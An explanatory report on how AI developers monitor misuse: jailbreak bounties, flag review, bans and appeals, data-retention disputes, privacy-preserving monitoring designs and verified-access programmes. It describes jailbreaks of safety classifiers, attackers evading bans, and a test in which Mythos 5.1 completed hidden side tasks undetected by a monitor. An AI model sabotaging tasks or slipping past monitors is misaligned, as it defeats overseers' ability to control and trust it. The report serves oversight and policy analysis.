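People who run covert operations also use AI for their paperwork, which helps investigators. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that created fake American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage criticism of the United States. The same accounts asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which disclosed some of the operators' security concerns.

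None of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities. This would be expected if the classifiers were working, but Fable 5 was available for little more than two months of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

### The team that watches for reports

Researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards through HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive security flaw reports. The 24/7 team that Anthropic announced in June monitors key channels for jailbreak submissions, and the company plans to use its proposed severity scale to decide how fast to act.

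Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic set no time limit for the confirmation and no deadline for less severe findings, which weakens the promise. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government.

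The company does not appear to have published the team's response times, or how many reports it has received and confirmed. Public dates give one rough estimate of how long a repair takes. The government acted on Amazon's report on June 12, and by June 30 Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Eighteen days would be far too slow in an emergency, but Anthropic considered this bypass minor, and nobody could use the technique in the meantime because the model was offline. The closest thing to a published result is the company's September 1 statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

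A separate programme pays for universal jailbreaks of the weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, one of its aims is to test whether the company's monitoring systems detect the attacks. Results from that test would be more informative than another count of successful jailbreaks, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have released any. More is public about its week-long contest in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and $55,000 in rewards for four teams. These figures indicate how hard people attacked the classifiers but don't measure how quickly anyone at Anthropic noticed.

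A developer may also review its stored traffic after an outside report. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company then reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had extracted truly dangerous material. Without stored records, Anthropic could have examined only the examples the researcher shared.

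### The work of reviewing flags

The hypothetical service described earlier produces about 50,000 flags a day, of which about 95 are correct. If staff spent two minutes on each flag, they would need

50,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 1,667 hours a day

Reviewing the flags would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts every day, or nearly 300 if each works five days a week. Each reviewer would read 240 flags a day, at two minutes per flag, and see a genuine case about once every two days. Few people could stay alert doing this, and two minutes is rarely enough to understand a software project or work out whether a company agreed to have its network tested.

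Developers therefore use AI models to do most of the reading. If a model dismissed 99% of the flags, reviewing the remaining 500 would take about 17 hours of staff time a day. But the model might also wrongly dismiss one in ten genuine cases, so nobody would review nine or ten of the 95 genuine cases.

Anthropic did a review of this sort after its own mistake. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning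 misuse.

Sonnet 5 reduced the reading to roughly one chat in 111,000, and reviewers could dismiss nearly all of those because they knew where the transcripts came from. A provider with millions of unfamiliar customers can't dismiss flags so easily. The review would also have missed any attack that Sonnet 5 didn't recognise. While the logging was off, finding the flagged traffic meant going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors.

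### Late detection and blind spots

Even fast monitoring may be too slow to protect an attacker's first victim. Anthropic investigated suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one attack, the suspects went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. Detecting such an attack the next morning would be too late to protect the first company.

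Monitoring could still protect later targets, since the attackers used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic doesn't say how long after the first misuse it acted.

Attackers also divide their work among AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each provider then has only part of the evidence. The companies share some of their findings, but generally after an investigation rather than while requests are arriving.

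Banning an account may not stop the person or group behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Anthropic has found operators who concealed themselves with foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and resellers that hid their IP addresses. No provider can monitor someone who switches to an open-weight model on a private computer, because the model's developer receives none of the traffic.

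### Closed accounts, appeals and reports to the authorities

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* page. Most of these bans probably had nothing to do with hacking or weapons. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or opening an account from a country it doesn't serve, and the totals don't separate bans by reason.

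A banned user can log in to find an appeal form and can usually export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing then have to request a review before they can work there again. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal, and this delay matters more to a firm that has built its product on Claude than to a casual user.

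In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans amount to

42,000 / 398,000 ≈ 10.6% of appeals

42,000 / 11,400,000 ≈ 0.37% of bans

The first percentage is probably higher than the rate of wrongful closures because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, especially if they opened hundreds of accounts automatically. The second is probably lower than that rate because some innocent users switch to another service instead of appealing. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. Still, 42,000 reversals in six months is about 230 a day, and each of those users was locked out until somebody corrected the decision.

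Appeals are harder when the provider can't read the conversations. OpenAI is testing a monitoring system in which its staff learn the type and severity of a problem but don't see the content. A customer contesting a decision can investigate using its own records and may choose to show some of them to OpenAI. That protects confidentiality, but a law firm might have to disclose a client's documents to prove it did nothing wrong.

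The law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, as OpenAI notes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes them to police. Hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, led to 12,614 of these reports, and a classifier for previously unknown material led to another 2,018.

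For other crimes, companies have more discretion. In the ShinyHunters investigation, for example, the attackers had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put stolen material on a public website to force a ransom. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted government authorities, other companies and the victims. Anthropic hasn't named the authorities or said what information it gave them, so outsiders can't tell whether the referral led to an arrest. Anthropic also accepts legal requests from police for users' data, including emergency requests.

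### Missing error rates

Researchers have published refusal rates and counts of successful attacks for the weapons classifiers, but almost nothing comparable exists for the monitoring of customers. A useful account would give the share of planted attacks that the monitors caught, the share of flags that proved correct and the usual delay before action. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some figures on moderation, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automated detection and user reports. But that reporting covers only certain features of Claude.ai, not the API.

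In one published measurement, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, acting as an AI agent, attempt hidden side tasks on a test called LinuxArena while a monitor based on Opus 4.8 looked for them. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason at length before acting, and in 22% when it couldn't. These figures aren't the monitor's miss rate, because some of the other attempts may have failed for reasons unrelated to the monitor. They are also weak evidence of how well monitoring catches human criminals, who can spread their work over months, accounts and companies.

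Without such tests on customer traffic, the published totals are hard to interpret. Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The cause could be more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement, and each would imply something different about how well monitoring works.

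## What monitoring costs in privacy, and designs that reduce it

A provider can compare requests made days apart only if somebody has kept them. But many large businesses had bought access to AI models under a contract term called zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its strongest models in June 2026. Customers objected, and by the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI were testing systems that search stored conversations without letting their own staff read them.

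### The 30-day rule

Since June 9, Anthropic has required every prompt and answer on its Covered Models to be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Automated systems search the stored conversations for misuse. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) adds that the company ruled out using the retained data for anything but safety, which includes reducing false alarms.

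After 30 days the system deletes a conversation automatically, unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The exception for flagged content could matter a good deal. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years. When misuse is rare, most flags are wrong. The hypothetical service with 50,000 false flags a day would, if it kept every flagged exchange for two years, end up holding

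50,000 × 730 = 36.5 million harmless exchanges

95 × 730 ≈ 69,000 harmful ones

Anthropic calls such cases rare, and the systems that trigger longer storage may be much more selective than the classifiers that block answers. But Anthropic hasn't published how many conversations it keeps past 30 days.

The rule changed nothing for most people, because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans and from businesses without special terms. It affected organisations with ZDR, whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could limit the effect by turning on retention in one workspace for Fable 5 and keeping ZDR everywhere else.

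Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic kept files that customers uploaded through one of its interfaces until the customers deleted them, and it could hold some cached data for up to 24 hours. A model also has to process a prompt in readable form before it can answer, so ZDR only limits how much anyone can read, steal or demand afterwards.

### Why regulated customers objected

Forrester pointed out that the rule overrode existing agreements. A company that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) lost it for any traffic it sent to Fable 5 and could not opt out.

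The complaint was sharpest among users of Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service through which companies rent models from several developers. With earlier models, prompts and answers had stayed inside AWS, and the developers never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that companies had relied on this guarantee to get Bedrock through legal and security reviews. To use Fable 5, they had to choose a setting that sent their data to Anthropic for 30 days. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that AWS had given up its main selling point, its role as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers.

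Regulated companies had to amend their data-processing agreements, add Anthropic to the list of firms that handle their customers' data, and recheck the legal basis for each use. American health-privacy law also generally requires hospitals to have a written contract, called a business associate agreement, with any supplier that handles patient records. Hospitals that used Bedrock had such a contract with AWS, but in June it wasn't clear whether they needed another one with Anthropic or could get one. One German practitioner on Reddit called the rule a "deal breaker" and guessed that many European companies would agree.

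AWS also gave security teams no warning, releasing the data-sharing setting in the same minute as the models. It recorded changes to the setting under a different label from other Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alerts would have missed them. An organisation that had explicitly set its account to zero retention was safer, because AWS blocks requests from such accounts to models that require storage.

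Banks and law firms objected mainly to strangers reading their data. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Anthropic found that these customers generally accepted the case for monitoring, and already monitored their own staff for insider threats. But they wanted any human review of flags to be done by their own employees, who already had the necessary clearance. Eight members of a group representing large American financial firms spent months working with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a human could look, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

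The Bedrock arrangement had changed by November. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores the Fable 5 traffic and doesn't share it with Anthropic, but AWS staff may review what a classifier flags. This restored the boundary that Farris had complained about losing. A bank that didn't want outsiders reading its files gained less, because Amazon's employees might now read them.

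### Was retention essential?

Anthropic expected its data retention rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule. It kept the rule because it considered retention essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

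Less than a month later, Anthropic made an exception, offering eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from September 1 while it finished building an alternative. Anthropic's terms restrict this to a company's internal business applications, though companies can also offer it to business customers of some products built on Claude. Anthropic can withdraw it if someone misuses it. On Bedrock it lasts until December 31.

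For up to four months, some large companies could use the model without leaving the record that Anthropic had called essential. Commercial pressure is one explanation, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and gets most of its revenue from businesses. But the exception also makes sense on safety grounds. A bank that Anthropic knows well is far less likely to be planning a break-in than an anonymous account with a new payment card. The main risks from such a bank are a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an agent that exceeds its instructions. Retention was more useful for some customers than for others, but the June rule did not account for this difference.

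### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which it described in outline, and promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) to business customers.

When a customer's software sends requests to the model, the existing checks still assess each exchange separately. The content then goes into storage, which under zero data retention (ZDR) is on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff don't.

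Automated software examines related exchanges together. If it finds a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to restrict or close the account, but its staff can't see the conversation unless the customer shares it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under zero data retention (ZDR).

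Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December it did not appear to have published the paper or announced a general release.

For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention. This stores far less about innocent users than keeping all traffic would. But it is weakest against the attacks that Anthropic cites to justify retention, because AWS would have no record of a step that looked harmless when the attacker took it.

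### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1 and said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a public beta opened to eligible customers on November 23.

The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Prompts and answers go into that storage as people and agents use Claude. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Automated systems then search a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities.

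When the software detects a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect the Safety Case from its own storage or have it sent to the software it already uses for security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team looks up the relevant transcripts itself. According to Abdullahi, the team then reports back to Anthropic.

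Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and for each time the monitoring software reads the data. The beta works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. In the September design, customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review were separate options, so a company's privacy depended on which ones it turned on.

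Accounts differ on how long customers must keep the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* gives the period as 30 days, the same as before, while The Stack reported that customers could apply their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions only a rolling window. The length matters because the software can't connect two requests if the customer deleted the first before the second arrived.

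| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the content is | Anthropic's or a cloud provider's systems | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who or what reads it | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in some cases | Automated systems and the customer | Automated systems and the customer |
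| Who gets an alert | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who can act on it | Anthropic or the cloud provider | OpenAI and the customer | The customer first, then Anthropic if the customer reports misuse |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since June 9 | In testing since August, no general release announced | Public beta since November 23 |

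Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, described Anthropic and OpenAI's disagreement in August as one about who keeps the evidence. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report by CBINEWS on OpenAI's system, gives his view that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep the alert. With EFS, Anthropic moved from the more intrusive position to one that is in some respects less intrusive than OpenAI's, because the customer receives both the alert and the evidence.

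### Can a customer investigate itself?

When the customer is the victim, it is probably the best investigator. If someone steals a retailer's API key and uses it to scan foreign servers at night, the retailer wants the thief out, and its staff can tell at once that no employee does this. The customer is probably also the best investigator when an agent breaks into an internal database although its user only wanted a report. A reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess what the agent had permission to do, while the customer can ask the person who gave the instructions.

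The arrangement is much weaker when the customer is to blame. The French advertising agency behind the 70 fake news sites would have gained nothing by investigating its own flags. Even an honest company may hesitate to tell Anthropic that an employee used Claude to break into a competitor's systems, because the report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic's September announcement didn't set a deadline for reviewing a flag or a penalty for ignoring one. AWS is stricter about its own abuse checks on Bedrock and may suspend a customer who doesn't answer its questions.

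Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting EFS to eligible organisations, since a criminal gang can't easily pass for a Wall Street bank. But as the option spreads through products built on Claude, the company reviewing the flags may know little about the people typing the prompts. A software firm with thousands of business customers, for example, may know its users only slightly better than Anthropic would, and much less well than a bank knows its staff.

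Separate storage may also hide attacks that span several customers. If each API key that the activist stole to attack European political parties had belonged to a different company with EFS, each company's account would have held only a small piece of the campaign, and none of the pieces might have looked suspicious enough to flag. Anthropic says EFS lets it correlate activity "across time and accounts", but it hasn't explained whether that includes accounts at different organisations. To connect those accounts, the software would have to take some data out of storage that each customer controls, perhaps only a fingerprint of the attacker's instructions, which would reveal much less than a transcript.

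Gogia pointed out that OpenAI's system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some record of it. That record could be a risk score, a summary or a full transcript, and the effect on privacy depends on which is stored.

### What the provider learns from a bare alert

OpenAI has to decide whether to act on an account without seeing what happened in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 10,000 business customers and serious misuse is under way at five of them. The monitoring software detects four of the five and wrongly raises an alert at 1% of the rest, which is about 100 companies. The chance that an alert is right is then

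4 / (4 + 100) ≈ 3.8%

A reviewer with the transcripts could probably clear most of the 100 innocent customers within a few days. With only a label such as "cyber, high severity", OpenAI can't tell a bank testing its own defences from a thief using the bank's key. If it suspends all 104 customers, it cuts off the 100 innocent ones. If it asks them to explain, an honest customer will investigate, but a guilty one will say that everything is fine.

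A severity level and repeated alerts both help. A second alert with the same error rates would sharply raise the odds of a true alarm if it were independent of the first, but the same harmless habit, such as a weekly security drill, would probably trigger both.

The label also reveals information. Suppose OpenAI receives a series of biology alerts from a drug company that has never announced any work on infectious disease. Without reading any of the company's research, OpenAI has learned that the company may be working in that area, which a competitor would pay to know. A provider may also keep the alerts longer than the prompts, since it needs some record of them to defend its decisions.

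Anthropic avoids some of these problems by sending flags to the customer, but it has less ability to intervene. If a customer's security team is slow to open a Safety Case, the attack continues in the meantime. Small companies rarely have staff who watch for alerts around the clock, which is partly why they depended on the provider to do so.

### Where the software runs, and who can check it

Encryption protects stored data from anyone without the key, but software that searches for misuse has to read the text. A customer that holds its own keys must therefore let the monitoring system use them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that a promise to keep data from employees doesn't cover the company's systems.

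When EFS runs on Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. Anthropic operates the safeguards on its own platform. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design EFS, described the split as "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." OpenAI has explained where the content is stored, but not which computers analyse it.

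EFS gives customers less privacy than zero data retention (ZDR), although Anthropic advertises it as giving them "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". ZDR leaves no stored conversations for monitoring software to search, whereas EFS requires the customer to store them and give the software access. EFS is still much more private than the June rule, and a bank that already logs its employees' work may lose nothing by using it. But a company that chose ZDR because it wanted no record to exist must now keep one and protect it.

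A customer can check part of this in its audit log, which should record each time the monitoring system read its storage. The customer could then spot unusually heavy or unexpected access. The log can't show what the software did with the text after reading it, so the customer has to trust the operator on that or find some technical proof.

One possible proof is confidential computing, proposed in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on private infrastructure. The monitoring program runs in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't inspect. In a check called remote attestation, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that its manufacturer built in. The customer's key server compares the fingerprint with that of a version that the customer, or an auditor it trusts, has already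 examined. The server releases the decryption key to the sealed area only if the two match, so the data stays encrypted if somebody has changed the program to copy prompts elsewhere.

Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to check that the program does only what it should. Updates make this difficult because a developer may want to change its detection software within hours of discovering a new attack, and every change produces a new fingerprint that somebody has to approve. Publishing the code lets customers inspect it, but also lets attackers do so. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals and incidents, where someone may need to see the content. OpenAI hasn't confirmed how much of this approach Private Safety Processing uses.

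When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed the criteria its software uses to classify something as unsafe. Gogia thought OpenAI's architecture was entirely feasible but expected verification to be the hard part. An auditor could make a useful start without access to anyone's confidential information by planting marked conversations in a test account, triggering some alerts, and checking what reached the provider.

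### Courts and police

Anyone who stores conversations may have to hand them over. In 2025, an American court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased themselves. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case. OpenAI said the preservation order didn't affect zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers because it had never kept their data.

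Police and governments may ask Anthropic for the content of conversations as well as account details. A 30-day limit on retention reduces how much they can obtain, but an investigator who asks before the data is deleted can have it preserved, and a conversation flagged by mistake may be kept for two years.

European companies also worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities require an American provider to produce data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data is stored abroad. Farris raised this concern in June, when Anthropic planned to hold the prompts itself. Customer-owned storage weakens the concern but may not remove it, because a court might have to decide whether a provider "controls" data that it doesn't hold but that its software has permission to decrypt. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether a lawsuit against it could force it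 to hand over logs in a customer's account.

Forrester suggested another way the government might gain access, noting that the 30-day period matched the one in a White House order on sharing new models with officials before release. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because that order concerns access to models rather than to customers' conversations.

EFS also makes the customer a more attractive target for legal demands. Suppose a former employee sues a bank for discrimination and asks for every prompt in which managers discussed the dismissal. Under ZDR, the bank might have nothing to produce unless its own software kept logs. With EFS, it has at least the prompts from the current retention window, and once the suit begins it may have to stop deleting them.

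### Data-protection duties

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Preventing computer crime is a legitimate purpose, and 30 days is short by the standards of security logs. Keeping all traffic is harder to justify than keeping only flagged traffic, and a developer would need to show that the narrower method misses serious attacks. Keeping traffic flagged by mistake for two years is even harder to justify. The Next Web describes retention by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the separate rules for health and financial records.

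Encryption doesn't remove all of these duties. Under the US Department of Health and Human Services' guidance on cloud computing, a company that stores encrypted patient records is a business associate even if it doesn't have the key. A hospital that kept its content on OpenAI's servers would therefore still need a suitable contract with OpenAI. Storing the content in the hospital's own cloud account avoids adding a custodian, but it makes the hospital responsible for a single log that may contain thousands of patients' details.

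Two companies set the data retention terms by contract. Patients, a law firm's clients and people whose emails an employee pastes into a prompt have no say in those terms, though they have the most to lose from a leak. They may not know that either company has their data.

### People without an enterprise contract

ZDR, Private Safety Processing and EFS are all for businesses. Axios reports that OpenAI's system leaves the settings for its Free, Plus, Go and Pro users unchanged, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June policy continues to apply to non-enterprise subscribers. A person who asks Claude about a divorce or an illness from a personal account can't keep the record in a private cloud with a private key. Safety is one reason for the difference, since providers most need to look for misuse in anonymous accounts.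 Bargaining power is another. The firms that helped design EFS included a quarter of the Fortune 100, while individual subscribers had no comparable say in the design.

Employees of those firms may not gain much privacy either. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer who knew nothing about the employee might have read a flagged conversation. With EFS, the employer's security team reads it. An employee who asked Claude how to report the company to a regulator would probably rather have the Anthropic reviewer read that conversation.

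### Lawful research that people avoid

Some people will avoid a lawful question if they think someone may read it later. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them remained legal. A virologist or a journalist who investigates extremists might react to AI monitoring in the same way, particularly since their ordinary work is likely to set off a classifier. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do. The comparison is imperfect because Wikipedia's readers feared a government and had not agreed to be monitored, while Fable 5's users accept monitoring as a term of service.

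Data storage requirements have prevented research in at least one documented case. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June because Anthropic would have stored its private questions for 30 days. Such tests are useful only while their questions stay secret. The foundation did not object to the search for hackers, but the storage rule applied to its traffic too, so the public lost an independent measurement of the model.

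## Verified users who get fewer restrictions

A classifier can't identify who sent a request, so it has to treat a vaccine researcher and an attacker the same way when both ask which mutations help a virus enter human cells. Trusted access programmes check who users are and what they want the model for, and the developer relaxes some safeguards for those who pass.

Even an imperfect check can help a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people who ask that question intends harm, and that the check admits 90% of honest applicants and 1% of attackers. The odds that a member is an attacker are then

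(1 × 0.01) / (9,999 × 0.9) ≈ 1 in 900,000

Attackers are 90 times rarer among members than among everyone who asks. But if another 10% of attackers get in by stealing a member's account, the odds that a member account is being used by an attacker rise to about 1 in 82,000, and most of the benefit is lost. An attacker inside the programme can also do more harm than an anonymous one, because members get answers that the public version withholds. Developers therefore keep some safeguards on for members and continue to monitor them. OpenAI tells applicants to its cybersecurity programme, in the application form *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect identity and purpose checks to prevent all misuse.

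### From invited partners to open applications

At first, Anthropic vetted users by hand. When it introduced the ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025, it exempted some customers after checking whether they were legitimate organisations, followed Anthropic's policies and kept their information secure.

Project Glasswing also worked by invitation. On June 9, 2026, its partners could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted but the biology safeguards still on. Anthropic planned a programme that other security organisations could apply to, but its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios there was no clear timeline. After the suspension in June, a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and DIGIT reported that partners abroad were still waiting when Fable 5 returned.

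OpenAI had taken applications from individuals for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme since February. The programme began with an automated identity check. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company then added higher tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence.

### Anthropic's cyber programme

Security workers now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Until October 6, the program had one level of access and covered only weaker models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

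| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
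| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank networks | Organisations | 25 | None |

For Defense Access, Anthropic verifies the person or business and asks for a description of the security work. Applicants for Red Team Access must also show that they are competent and authorised. A company's own team, for example, must supply evidence of an established security programme and of its testers' skills, and confirm that somebody with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. This is only a general assurance, so a member could still attack a system without permission. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

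Some prohibitions, including those on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, apply to everyone. Anthropic (2026) told an approved member in a September email that it would continue to block ransomware development whatever the member's status. The classifiers for biology and other subjects also stay on. Members may still get false alarms on permitted work, and can ask staff to review a particular block.

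By default, Anthropic keeps programme members' data, and people may review what its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support that human review, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there.

An approved company may use its access only on its own systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service or product. Its staff can run the model and hand over a finished report, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. If it did, one approved firm could pass its privileges on to thousands of unvetted people.

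Anthropic published a figure for Glasswing but does not appear to have said how many people or organisations belong to this programme.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now calls its cyber programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply for Blue if they have a paid plan, live in a supported region and protect their account with a physical security key. They also have to pass an identity check, and OpenAI rejects anyone whose documents show they are under 18.

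OpenAI reviews organisations separately. It may ask about their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do, and it considers how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last criterion favours a company whose product protects millions of computers over a consultant with three clients, although the consultant may be no more likely to misuse the model.

Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra, OpenAI's flagship, keeps its standard safeguards for them. Red members can get fewer refusals from Astra too, and can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. To use the newer GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs a further approval and must connect from network addresses that OpenAI has accepted in advance. If it uses zero data retention, it must also set up Private Safety Processing, so its use of the model is still monitored across requests.

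Daybreak members get the standard safeguards on each API request unless the request specifies Daybreak. A company can therefore use Daybreak for a malware investigation without relaxing the safeguards on its customer-service chatbot.

### Access for biologists

In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would be able to use its strongest model without the biology and chemistry safeguards "in the coming weeks". About 12 weeks later, on September 1, it announced that it and the US government had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which they had developed together. The programme relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and development but leaves the others in place.

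Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) had offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but the subscriptions left the biology safeguards in place. As IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) points out, an organisation can't get biology access by paying more. It has to pass a vetting process, which Anthropic had described only in general terms as of September.

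IntuitionLabs also cites Anthropic documents that describe the biology programme as an invite-only beta and indicate that Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers in the same categories as Fable 5. Verified scientists therefore still face a classifier, but a more permissive one. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting organisations to apply, but it does not appear to have said how many scientists have joined.

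OpenAI offers something similar to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it. It considers their biosafety, security and intended use, then lets its models answer in more detail on dual-use subjects but keeps some blocks in place. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for legitimate researchers.

### A small virology laboratory applies

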